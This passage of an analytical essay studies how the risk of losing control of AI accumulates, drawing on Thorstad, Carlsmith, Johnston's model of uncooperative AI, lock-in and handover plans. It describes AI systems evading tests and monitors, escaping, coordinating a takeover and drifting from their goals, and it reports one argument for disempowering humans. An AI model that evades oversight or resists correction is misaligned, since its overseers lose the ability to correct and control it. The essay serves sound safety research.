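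That in turn requires the dangerous period to be short. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of getting through two centuries is 64%, through ten is 11%, and through fifty is about 1 in 70,000.

The risk afterwards must also be tiny. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, considers a scenario in which humanity could live on Earth for another billion years, or ten million centuries. Even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires a constant risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). A 50% chance requires about 1 in 14 million. The higher of these limits is still about 100,000 times lower than the estimates for this century.

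Thorstad thinks that if risk is high now because technology has become so destructive, as people usually say, then the far more powerful technology of the future should make it higher still. Something would have to reverse that trend for risk to fall, and he finds the proposed explanations of how this would happen too weak.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad answers that they don't explain how this would happen or how it would reduce the risk by so much. One form of wisdom would be for nations to act as one. But a country with 5% of the world's population would then have reason to protect only twenty times as many people as before, which he considers far too small an increase. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but he doubts that a superintelligent machine able to control all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

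Thorstad thinks the existential risk Kuznets curve is probably the best argument for the time of perils. He was discussing an earlier version by Aschenbrenner, in which consumption was the source of danger. But he notes that the people most worried about existential risk expect most of it to come from technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And countries have an incentive to let others pay for global safety, so actual spending may be far from optimal.

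Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it well. They say their 2024 model avoids Thorstad's criticism of the earlier one. It does address the point about consumption, because in it technology raises the risk directly, but it doesn't address the point about incentives. They acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result.

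Defenders can also reply that Thorstad places the burden of proof unfairly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. If the risk is high now, it has risen far above its level for most of history, and a return to low risk isn't obviously harder to believe than permanently high risk. I think this reply is fair, but it doesn't establish how low the risk would fall. It is weaker for superintelligence, because humans have never lived alongside one and have no earlier period of safe control to return to.

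The required drop is less daunting if it can happen gradually. In Ord's series, risk starts at 1% per century and falls by the same proportion each century, passing below 1.8 in a million after about 82 centuries. Surviving for a much shorter period also requires a smaller drop. A 90% chance of lasting ten centuries requires a constant risk of about 1% per century, which is well below 20% but far above one in a million.

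This gradual route depends on people who don't exist yet. Thorstad argues in a series of blog posts, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that people today may reduce the risk in their own century and perhaps in nearby ones, but have little predictable influence on distant ones. Ord can reply that knowledge and institutions last. Still, no generation can force the next to stay within the risk budget, and recklessness in one century could use up what had been saved over many.

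### What carries over to control of AI

The finite-sum condition applies to any loss that people cannot reverse. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same kind of calculation for an "absorbing loss of human control over AI", meaning one that humans can't undo. The model covers a period of rapid progress that lasts 18 months at full speed. Some of the risk comes from using AI systems at their current level of ability and builds up month by month. The rest comes from each step to a more capable system. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers both kinds of risk from then on.

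This builds on Ord's idea that some work has a lasting effect on risk, but here the risk falls much faster. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would otherwise be, a reduction that takes about ten centuries in Ord's series. Gan fitted this rate to other people's judgements about the benefits of a pause, not to measurements of what safety research achieves.

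Even at that pace, the outcome depends heavily on what happens after the period of rapid progress. Gan's main scenario starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Doing more safety research, mostly early and with computing power taken from customers, cuts this to 51%. Both figures assume that the danger ends when the AI systems stop becoming more capable. In a variant where the danger continues, one of Gan's spending rules leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, even though safety research goes on. The risk keeps falling and its sum over time is finite, but that sum is nearly 5.

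Gan's model and the simplest model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imply different effects of a pause in AI development. In the simplest model, risk depends only on the level of technology, so a pause keeps the risk where it is, and a permanent pause makes disaster certain. In Gan's model, a pause stops the danger from new steps, while the danger from existing systems keeps falling because safety research continues. The disagreement is over whether people can learn to make AI safer without making it more capable.

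Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a complete halt is safest if all the danger comes from developing new technology. But in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they argue that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of progress that minimises total risk is typically above zero. Progress can bring technical solutions sooner and make people rich enough to pay for safety.

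Estimates of existential risk don't measure the risk of losing control of AI, because an existential catastrophe and a loss of control can each happen without the other. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes a scenario in which a benevolent AI takes over and people enjoy great abundance. Humans would have lost control permanently, but whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential lies in governing itself. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* describes what Ord calls a "world in chains", in which a human totalitarian regime rules forever. That would be an existential catastrophe even if the regime had perfect control of its AI systems.

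Losing control might even bring about existential security. Thorstad mentions, but doesn't pursue, the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every existential risk. If that entity were a trustworthy AI that nobody could overrule, existential risk might fall to almost nothing as soon as humans permanently lost control. Someone who wants humans to stay in charge can't count this as a success, so they have fewer ways to reduce the risk than Ord does.

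Ord's reasons for expecting risk to fall apply to control only under certain conditions. Knowledge about how to control AI would have to remain useful as the systems changed. The technological ceiling he describes would help only if AI systems stopped becoming more capable while humans could still control them.

The economic argument is harder to apply to superintelligence. It assumes that spending on safety can reduce the risk faster than advancing technology raises it, which nobody has shown in this case. It also assumes a planner who can choose more safety at any time before the catastrophe. If people came to depend on AI a little more each year, they might gradually lose that ability, and have the least of it by the time they were rich enough to want more safety.

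## How the yearly risk could be pushed down, and what would stop it

Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts, mostly by adding spares and repairing faults before they spread. The same methods might make the yearly risk of losing control fall fast enough that the sum of the risks over all future years stays finite. But these methods have known weaknesses, which superintelligence could expose.

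### Redundancy and common-cause failure

Suppose humans lose control permanently only if all their safeguards fail in the same year. The safeguards might include software that monitors the AI, a second AI that checks its work, and a crew who can cut its power. If n safeguards fail independently, each with a yearly chance q, the chance that they all fail in a given year is q^n. Five such safeguards, each with a 1% chance of failing per year, leave a yearly risk of 0.01^5, or 1 in 10 billion.

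It doesn't take many safeguards to cover a very long time. Over T years the total risk is about T × q^n, as long as that number is small. To keep the total below a limit L, humans need

n ≥ log(T / L) / log(1 / q)

With q at 1%, three safeguards keep the total risk below 1% for 1,000 years, and six do so for a billion years. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the time, because each extra safeguard allows a hundred times as many years at the same total risk. People could keep the total risk low forever by adding safeguards at longer and longer intervals. If they started with three, added a fourth after 10 years, a fifth after 100 and a sixth after 1,000, and kept adding one each time the total number of years grew tenfold, the yearly risks would add up to about 0.001% over all time.

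These figures depend on the failures being independent. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats several safeguards at once. In this example it defeats all of them, perhaps because every monitor has the same blind spot. The yearly risk is then 0.1% + 99.9% × q^n:

| Safeguards, each failing 1% of the time | Yearly risk if independent | Control half-life | Yearly risk with a 0.1% common cause | Control half-life |
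|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 years | 1.1% | 63 years |
| 2 | 0.01% | 6,900 years | 0.11% | 630 years |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 690,000 years | 0.1% | 692 years |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 6.9 billion years | 0.1% | 693 years |

Safeguards beyond the second barely reduce the yearly risk. The common cause keeps that risk at or above 0.1%, however many safeguards there are, until people remove the cause itself.

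Safeguards for AI may well share causes of failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven AI safety techniques against seven ways such techniques can fail, to see how far their weaknesses overlap. It points out that if every technique failed under the same conditions, using several would give no more protection than using one.

The problem is worse if the safeguards are AI systems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the mistakes that the language models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means rising and falling together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

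If two safeguards each fail with probability q, and their failures have correlation r, the chance that both fail is q² + r × q × (1 − q). When q is 1%, that chance is 0.01% with no correlation, 0.21% with a correlation of 0.2, and 0.77% with a correlation of 0.77. In the last case, the second safeguard removes less than a quarter of the risk. Wrong forecasts differ from failed safeguards, and nobody has measured the correlation for real safeguards against a powerful AI.

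*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. If this trend continued, common-cause failures would become more likely just as people came to rely on AI to supervise AI. Buying monitors from different companies would help somewhat, but safeguards of a different kind, such as hardware that people can inspect themselves, would probably help more.

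### Repair and second chances

People can also lower the yearly risk by repairing lapses. If there is a 10% chance of a serious lapse each year and people repair 99% of lapses, the yearly risk of permanent loss is 10% × 1%, or 0.1%. To bring it down to 0.01%, they would have to make lapses ten times rarer or repair 99.9% of them. People can also learn from the lapses they repair, so the repair rate might rise over time.

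People can repair a lapse only if they notice it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a plan for noticing lapses in AI systems about as capable as human experts. Developers train a model and then audit it by several largely independent methods, including examining its internal workings. If they find signs of misalignment, meaning that the model pursues goals they didn't intend, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after its release. Anthropic considers no single method reliable enough, but expects half a dozen together to catch any dangerous model at this level.

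Anthropic acknowledges that, under the plan, developers who keep retraining until a model passes the tests may end up selecting a misaligned model that the tests can't catch. Suppose that a sound model always passes and a misaligned one passes 1% of the time. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned, but that share rises to about half if 99% of attempts do. The same tests therefore give far less protection if sound models are hard to train, and nobody knows how hard it would be to train a sound superintelligence.

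Anthropic also expects the plan to become less reliable once AI systems reason much better than people. Existing training methods would probably work less well, and a system might evade the tests in ways no human tester had thought of. Anthropic hopes that by then earlier AI systems could do much of the safety research.

People disagree about how many lapses could still be repaired at that stage. Yampolskiy thinks humanity would get only one chance, which would mean that none could be. Others expect developers to make many attempts at aligning general AI, and to learn from each, before any system is more powerful than the rest of humanity.

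The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), separates several questions here. People can learn from any failure that doesn't end their power, for example by catching an AI that tries to take over. They can't learn from a successful takeover, so the first critical try comes when AI systems first become able to succeed if they choose to. That moment could arrive in different ways:

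- **One AI could take over alone.** Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system.
- **Several AIs could take over by working together.** This is harder to prevent, because the defence against one superintelligent AI would probably consist largely of other AIs. People could try to stop them from communicating.
- **Many AIs could seek power at around the same time without any agreement.** A war might give them all an opening, or one visible attempt might prompt the rest. Cutting off communication wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

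In the last case, the repair rate depends heavily on how close together the lapses come. If two AIs escape six months apart, people may have regained full control from the first before they have to deal with the second, but they may not if the escapes are only days apart. People who could repair ten lapses over a decade might be unable to repair the same ten in a week, so whatever makes AI systems fail together also makes their failures harder to repair.

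Carlsmith thinks much depends on whether people can learn enough about an AI's motives while the stakes are still low, given that the AI might be trying to defeat their tests. He doesn't try to settle this question.

### When uncooperative AI dies out and when it grows

If AI systems help to build and monitor their successors, a failure can spread from one generation to the next. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), by David Johnston, models this process mathematically by tracking the AI labour that goes into developing new AI. In the model, some of this labour is uncooperative, meaning it makes later systems harder to oversee and passes the same tendency on to them.

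In the model, humans and cooperative AI systems produce some uncooperative labour by accident, which Johnston calls leakage, and uncooperative AI produces more by reproducing itself. Humans and cooperative AI counter this by finding and fixing misbehaviour.

Let f be the share of misbehaviour that has been fixed, and let r be how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. While the uncooperative share is small, each unit of uncooperative labour is replaced by about r × (1 − f) units. Uncooperative activity dies out if this number is below 1 and there is no leakage, and it grows if the number is above 1. Epidemiologists use a similar number to tell whether an infection will spread.

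Leakage prevents uncooperative activity from dying out completely, because it keeps adding more. If k is the leakage rate and humans do only a tiny part of the work, the uncooperative share settles at roughly

k × (1 − f) / (1 − r × (1 − f))

Johnston's central estimates are about 6% for k, 1 for r and, at present, about 28% for f. With these values, the formula gives 16%. The full model settles at about 25%, because uncooperative AI also develops ways of evading detection, which lowers f as the amount of uncooperative AI grows.

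With this feedback, a small increase in r can lead to a full takeover by uncooperative AI. In a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control to AI?*, Johnston reports that an increase of 3–4% is enough.

He treats any share above 10% as high risk, while admitting that the line is somewhat arbitrary. Each of these changes would bring the central estimate below it:

| Change | Size needed |
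|---|---|
| Less leakage | About half the estimated rate |
| Weaker self-reproduction | r below 0.7 |
| More monitoring | About three times as much |
| Faster fixing of known problems | About six times as fast |

Faster fixing alone can't bring the uncooperative share of AI labour below about 8%, because people can fix only what they have noticed. If less of today's AI labour were uncooperative, or human developers made fewer mistakes, the share would still reach the same level in the long run.

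That result conflicts with Ord's hope that safety work has lasting effects. In EleutherAI's model, existing monitoring methods lose value as AI labour grows, because larger and more complex systems can fail in new ways. Monitoring effort has to grow with AI just to keep up. Cooperative AI can supply that effort, but only while the large majority of AI remains cooperative.

Johnston also ran the model with many combinations of plausible values, and the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of them. When he let leakage and self-reproduction fluctuate over time, that 35% fell to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and how extreme the fluctuations were. A bad spell may lead to permanent loss of control, while a good one adds little safety, so the two don't cancel out. A stable uncooperative minority could therefore create a risk floor if every year brought some minimum chance of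 a spell bad enough to cause such a loss, but the model doesn't estimate that chance.

The model's inputs are weakly supported. Johnston starts from evidence that recent models misbehave in about 2.5% of cases, and guesses that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour. He then assumes that all of it can reproduce itself, which he says isn't true today. If only a tenth could, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5%. He writes in the companion post that he puts little weight on the outputs as predictions. The model is more useful for showing what affects the outcome, including the self-reproduction rate, r, which has a large effect.

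### AI institutions that could last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is much more optimistic about stability. It argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It doesn't argue that anyone will build one. Its case assumes AI at about human level, enough time to learn how to give the AI the intended goals, and an institution that already dominates the world's economy and armed forces.

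Computers can correct errors in stored information by comparing copies. The chance that random damage changes most of the copies falls exponentially as the number of copies increases. Calculations can be protected in the same way, with several machines performing each step and the most common answer going on to the next. To keep the error rate of the whole calculation constant as the number of steps, w, increases, the hardware has to grow only in proportion to log(w). The number of independent safeguards grows at the same slow rate.

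When a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of error, Finnveden proposed storing every bit five times and resetting all five copies each day to the majority value. He assumed an error rate of about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. At least three of the five copies would have to go wrong on the same day to corrupt a bit, and the chance of this happening anywhere in the petabyte over a billion years is about 0.01%.

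He then added five separate sites, each with a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day, and assumed that someone would replace lost data within a day. The chance that all five sites ever fail on the same day is about 0.04%. The scheme takes 25 times the original storage, though an institution would need it only for its most important files. The scheme also needs a working civilisation to supply power and replace old hardware.

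Both parts of the calculation assume that failures are independent. Finnveden and colleagues consider this reasonable for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor that destroys a whole computer. They conclude that with copies all over the world, only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy the information.

**Natural disasters.** Ord estimates that natural disasters pose an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 this century. Most of these disasters would threaten an AI-run institution much less than they threaten people. Computers don't catch human diseases, and they could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or a volcano blocked the sun for years. The institution could last until the sun made the Earth uninhabitable, and longer if it spread into space.

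**Hostile actors.** The institution could give every essential job to loyal AI systems, so that no strike or mutiny could bring it down. If necessary, it could assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues expect computing to become cheap enough for this. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a hack might do more damage when power is highly centralised. They make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be as strong as the institution.

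Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it doesn't prevent **goal drift**, in which an AI's goals change as it correctly processes new information. An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and its goals may be hard to separate from everything else it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting systems to a state that has passed thorough tests. Systems that have learned little could supervise those that have learned a lot, and the institution could have many fresh copies vote on important decisions and follow the majority.

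They find the arguments about storing information and preventing outside disruption seemingly solid. They are less sure that people could give AI the right goals and prevent drift, and they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it by stopping all progress. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they say this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20%.

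An institution wouldn't need such stability from the start. It could first make itself safe for a few decades, then use that time to learn how to last for centuries. If it kept doing this, its yearly risk would keep falling, much as it does in Ord's series.

### Rivals and changing interpretations

Military competition may be the hardest source of instability to remove. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), argued that advanced technology could remove many of the things that have always changed societies, including ageing, the turnover of generations and natural events. He was less sure that it could remove competition, because rival governments could still attack each other however advanced they became. Competition might end if one power gained an enormous lead, if the great powers divided space between them, or if defence were much easier than attack. He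 found long-term stability plausible but was "far from confident in the thinking here".

Finnveden and colleagues don't remove this doubt, because they assume an institution with no serious rivals. They say it could come about if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Whether those powers would agree is a political question, which can't be settled through error correction.

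An institution could also preserve its founding text perfectly and still change what it does, because someone has to interpret the text. Finnveden and colleagues use the Bible as an example. People still have the words, but they can't ask the writers about a new technology. An AI-run institution could instead store whole minds and start a fresh copy whenever a difficult question arose.

The fresh copy would still have to learn how the world had changed before it could judge, and its answer might depend on who briefed it and in what order. It may be unclear whether a new answer is drift or a sensible response to new facts. Finnveden and colleagues say this depends on the original goal. They propose briefing many copies differently and comparing the answers, which they expect to make the result much less arbitrary.

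Voting among copies works only if they don't all make the same mistake. One reader imagined a civilisation that aims to create as much happiness as possible. An AI finds a persuasive argument for a more efficient way to do this, but the argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that all the AIs share. If they vote on it, the majority accepts it. Adding more copies of the same mind doesn't prevent this kind of error, which is called a common-cause failure.

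Finnveden replied that an extremely cautious institution could avoid giving its AIs any task that resembled ethics or philosophy, though this seemed to him like a bad idea. The reader doubted that any filter could recognise all dangerous reasoning, and pointed out that using new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. An institution might therefore have to give up much of its progress to be sure of its goals.

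### Why a stable institution isn't enough

An AI-run institution could be stable without remaining under human control. It might faithfully pursue its founders' goals for a million years while nobody alive could change them. Even if the AI never malfunctioned, humans would have permanently lost the ability to direct, correct or stop it. The institution might also outlast humanity, since it could survive disasters that people could not.

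Formation Research, a group that studies how societies could become permanently fixed, accepts the argument about error correction and sees it as a danger. In the past, even the most rigid regimes changed somewhat when a new leader took over. A digital ruler, or an AI with a harmful goal, could avoid such changes. The group suggests countermeasures such as regular restarts or deliberately introduced errors, but says some would fail against superintelligence. If error correction works this well, it also strengthens the premise that humans could never regain control after losing it.

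Lock-in can itself be a repeated risk. Karnofsky observes that a society still open to change keeps getting new chances to become locked in, while one that is already locked in may stay that way indefinitely. Stability therefore protects human control only if people establish a stable society that preserves that control before someone locks in one that doesn't.

A stable institution keeps humans in control only if it preserves living people's authority over it, including their authority to change its goals or shut it down. Finnveden and colleagues suggest something close to this when they describe an institution that resists all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting. They also note that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let the population vote to change the system.

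If the premise held, all the methods that protect a goal would protect human control. But the institution would have to keep interpreting human authority correctly, and error correction helps least with interpretation. For example, the institution would have to distinguish a free vote from one that its own AI systems had manipulated, and people who depended on those systems for information might be unable to tell the difference either. Measures against drift could also interfere with human control, because blocking unsettling ideas might prevent people from reconsidering their goals.

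The argument would also have to apply to superintelligence, but Finnveden and colleagues rely on AI at about human level, partly because people understand it better. They warn that a loyal AI may not understand what a much more capable one is doing, so the institution might have to ban all AI superior to its own. Humans would then keep control by preventing anyone from building a superintelligence, rather than by controlling one.

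## The view that control should be temporary or never attempted

Some people accept that the risk of losing control accumulates and conclude that humans shouldn't try to keep control of superintelligence forever. Some would keep control only until a more durable arrangement is ready, usually one run by AI systems that people have good reason to trust. Others would never build a superintelligence, so that nobody would have to control one.

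### How long to wait

A time limit keeps the total risk below certainty even if the yearly risk never falls. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of permanently losing control within 30 years is about 3%, and with a yearly risk of 1% it is 26%. Someone who believes the yearly risk can't be reduced below some minimum can therefore still favour temporary control.

The handover at the end carries a risk of its own. Let q be the chance that it goes wrong, for example because the AI has goals that its developers failed to notice. If humans keep control for n years at a hazard rate of p and then hand over:

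chance of success = (1 − p)^n × (1 − q)

Let q′ be what q would be a year from now. Handing over today succeeds with probability 1 − q, so waiting a year is better if

(1 − p) × (1 − q′) > 1 − q

which rearranges to

q − q′ > p × (1 − q′)

When q′ is small, the right-hand side is almost exactly p, so waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers q by more than roughly that year's hazard rate. If the handover is still very risky, a smaller improvement is enough. When q′ is 50%, for instance, q has to fall by only half of p, because half the time a loss of control during the year would only prevent a handover that would have failed anyway.

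As an invented example, suppose q is 20% today and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year:

| Years before handover | q at handover | Total chance of failure at 1% a year | Total chance of failure at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 16% | 9% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 27% | 4% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 63% | 10% |

The best time to hand over control is after 8 years if the hazard rate is 1%, and after 29 years if it is 0.1%. At 1%, waiting 30 years is worse than handing over control immediately.

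Looking only one year ahead can mislead. If a research programme needs ten years and produces nothing useful before the end, each year looks wasted on its own. It is then better to compare the whole drop in q with roughly ten times p.

### Plans for a handover

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a detailed case for handing over to AI systems. He argues that control becomes infeasible once AI systems are capable enough, so his plan doesn't involve controlling a superintelligence even temporarily. Humans would control AI systems up to about the level of top human experts, then let those systems develop their successors, manage other dangers and make strategic decisions. He would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than this work requires, because weaker systems are less likely to be plotting against their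 developers and are easier to check.

Greenblatt would prefer to have more time, but he writes mainly about a developer in a hurry. While such a developer waits, the hazard comes from rival AI projects, foreign adversaries and terrorists as well as from its own AI. Waiting also uses up its lead over rivals, and the AI systems would need that lead after the handover to make their successors safe. So beyond some point, further delay could raise q.

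He thinks that with a good start and about a month's lead, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks, though he puts a question mark after the figure. This doesn't mean q is below 10%, because the estimate assumes that the first systems aren't scheming against people, and he considers preventing scheming a large part of the difficulty.

Preparation could greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated this risk at 7% under the plan with the most political support and 75% with almost no effort on safety. These figures aren't estimates of q alone, and the plans differ in political support as well as in time. Still, if ten years of preparation could lower the risk from 75% to 7%, it would be worth accepting a yearly risk of up to about 12% during those years.

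AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also recommends a ten-year delay. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* calls for a "verified slowdown", so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of a single year. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the technical plan is to stop at the weakest AI that could take over AI research and safety work, and by default to hand over to it once people have made sure it is aligned. Over a ten-year wait, a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 1%, and a yearly risk of 1% adds up to nearly 10%.

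### Is handing over already a loss of control?

An obvious objection is that a handover brings about what people were trying to avoid. In *Types of handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they rely on AI systems not to take over, though the systems could if they chose to. People hand off decisions when the systems in practice decide what happens, even if a human still signs the orders.

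An AI can be honest and obedient without sharing its overseers' values. Kokotajlo compares such an AI to a chief executive who would never deceive the board and would step down if asked, but whose values differ from the board's. The board could trust this person completely and still regret the appointment. He also describes a fictional committee with authority over an obedient superintelligence. Whenever the members object to something, the AI patiently explains why they are wrong and they end up agreeing, until eventually they stop objecting.

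If control has to last, handing off trust to AI systems means giving it up, unless people could take the power back by force. Greenblatt accepts this. He wants the systems to keep accepting correction from some group of humans, who would still make the long-run decisions about values. But their decisions would hold only because the systems allowed it.

Whether such a handover counts as a failure depends on why people wanted control. If they wanted the power to stop AI, every such handover is a failure, so q is 100% and preparation can't lower it. But q could be small if they care about what the AI systems do afterward.

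In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further and argues that the best future has humans "disempowered in some sense". He expects well-made AI to become wiser and more virtuous than people, and thinks a future under human control would probably waste most of its potential value. On that view, permanent human control would be a poor outcome even if it carried no risk.

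He points out that voters already hand power to elected representatives. But voters can dismiss a government at the next election, and they might have no way to dismiss a superintelligence. One route he favours is giving digital minds political rights, after which they could become numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. It is hard to see how people would reverse that. He does suggest a compromise in which humans keep the resources near Earth.

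Human control has dangers of its own. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay argued that if people kept making the decisions about ever more powerful weapons for another few hundred years, the risks would accumulate and nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably destroy them. Counting only losses of control to AI leaves this risk out.

An AI left in charge could also drift away from the goals people gave it. If it had a fixed chance each year of turning against those goals, risk would keep accumulating after the handover. The waiting rule therefore works only if q includes everything that could go wrong after that point. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* observes that even misaligned AI systems would worry that their successors might not share their goals. Whoever is in charge therefore faces much the same problem as humans did.

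Greenblatt's answer is what he calls a Basin of Good Deference. If the first systems are good enough, they will make their successors better aligned and wiser, and those successors will do the same. If the first system carries a 5% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 10%, as in Ord's falling series.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but he says it is unclear how it works and how hard it would be to reach. Staying in it might take almost no extra effort, or ten times as much as making the systems more capable.

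People may also disagree about what counts as drift. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over control only to AI systems willing to change their values in response to good arguments. A developer who wanted to preserve today's values would see some of those changes as failures.

### Not building superintelligence

Yampolskiy thinks no amount of preparation would make superintelligence controllable. "The only way to win this game is not to play it," he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024. At the time, he favoured a pause until developers could, among other things, explain a system's workings, predict its intermediate steps, verify it and control it. If these proved impossible, the pause would become a permanent ban. By September 2026, he was saying on The Great Simplification that "a pause is not enough" and that the ban had to be permanent from the start.

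He would still build narrow systems, such as one that folds proteins but can't drive a car or play chess, and he thinks they could provide most of the benefits. He also appeals to leaders' self-interest, arguing that neither the American president nor the Chinese Communist Party would stay in charge after building something more capable than all humans combined. If one company stopped alone, competitors would take its place, so he wants the two governments to make all the leading developers stop at once.

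The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a ban that could eventually end. It would cover AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. Governments would track the computing power used for AI and cap how much developers could use to train and run a system. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for any harm. Humanity might later deliberately choose to build something more powerful, but only once it knew how to do so safely.

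In the meantime, people would build what Aguirre calls Tool AI. This could include a general system that doesn't act on its own, a superhuman system for a single task, or a combination of simpler parts that people can monitor. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he asks for a guarantee wherever a tool acts autonomously. The guarantee would give the probability of failure and a reason to believe it, which amounts to a hazard rate with evidence behind it.

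Aguirre accepts that cures for many diseases would take longer, which he considers a real drawback. He argues that waiting is still better than rushing because almost everyone could enjoy the benefits later, though people who died in the meantime would miss them. He considers the tools "probably" manageable, at least while they remain comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025. By September 2026, Yampolskiy was saying that leading developers had AI something like a junior machine-learning researcher, able to write code and run experiments.

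*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty text for a similar delay, which could last decades, until people can build superintelligence safely. Such a ban is a waiting period, so the waiting rule applies. The hazard rate is then the yearly chance that the ban fails beyond repair, plus any risk from the AI still in use.

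The rule suits Yampolskiy's position less well. If the chance of failure stays at 99% however long people prepare, then under the rule people should build superintelligence immediately, because only the final outcome counts and the years before it have no weight. Yet even a ban that collapsed after 80 years would let most people alive today live out their lives.

### A ban must also hold every year

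Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that "not doing things is very easy." That is true for one person, but a ban works only if everyone able to build a superintelligence refrains every year. If b is the yearly chance that someone builds one, the chance that the ban lasts follows the same formula as the chance that control lasts, with b in place of p.

The yearly risk might rise over time. Yampolskiy said in 2024 that building general AI still took an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But he expects computing to keep getting exponentially cheaper, and he said regulation would not help once a desktop computer was enough, because "any kid in the garage" could do it.

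Better methods also reduce the computing power a developer needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the amount needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year to about a third of the previous year's level. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, even if chips became no cheaper. A legal limit set at a hundredth of the computing power needed to train a superintelligence would have no safety margin left after a little over four years.

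Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but the limit would eventually reach ordinary computers. A ban would probably slow the improvement in methods too, since the estimate comes from a period of heavy spending on AI research. But even a slow rise in b matters. If b started at 0.1% and grew by a tenth each year, the chance that the ban would fail within 50 years would be about 70%, compared with 5% if b stayed at 0.1%.

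Defenders of a ban can reply that a violation need not be final, because others may notice it and restore the ban before anyone finishes a superintelligence. Suppose somebody starts a forbidden project in 5% of years and inspectors stop 90% of these projects in time. The yearly risk is then 0.5%, and the risk over a century is 39%, compared with 99% without inspectors. Aguirre thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Inspectors would also have an easier job than the guards of a superintelligence, because their opponents would be people with weaker AI.

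Inspectors would have to act early, however. Yampolskiy warns that a system may be able to escape while its developers are still testing it, so finding the project at that stage could be too late. Cheaper computing would make projects easier to hide as well as to start. If inspectors stopped only half of the projects in time, the yearly risk would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%, even if the number of people trying did not increase.

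## Whether risk accumulates in human time or machine time

The yearly risk has so far meant the risk in a calendar year. But an AI system may think much faster than people do. If the risk of losing control grows with the amount of thinking the system does, a century with a system that thinks 50 times faster than people would carry 5,000 years' worth of risk.

### The prisoner and the slow executive

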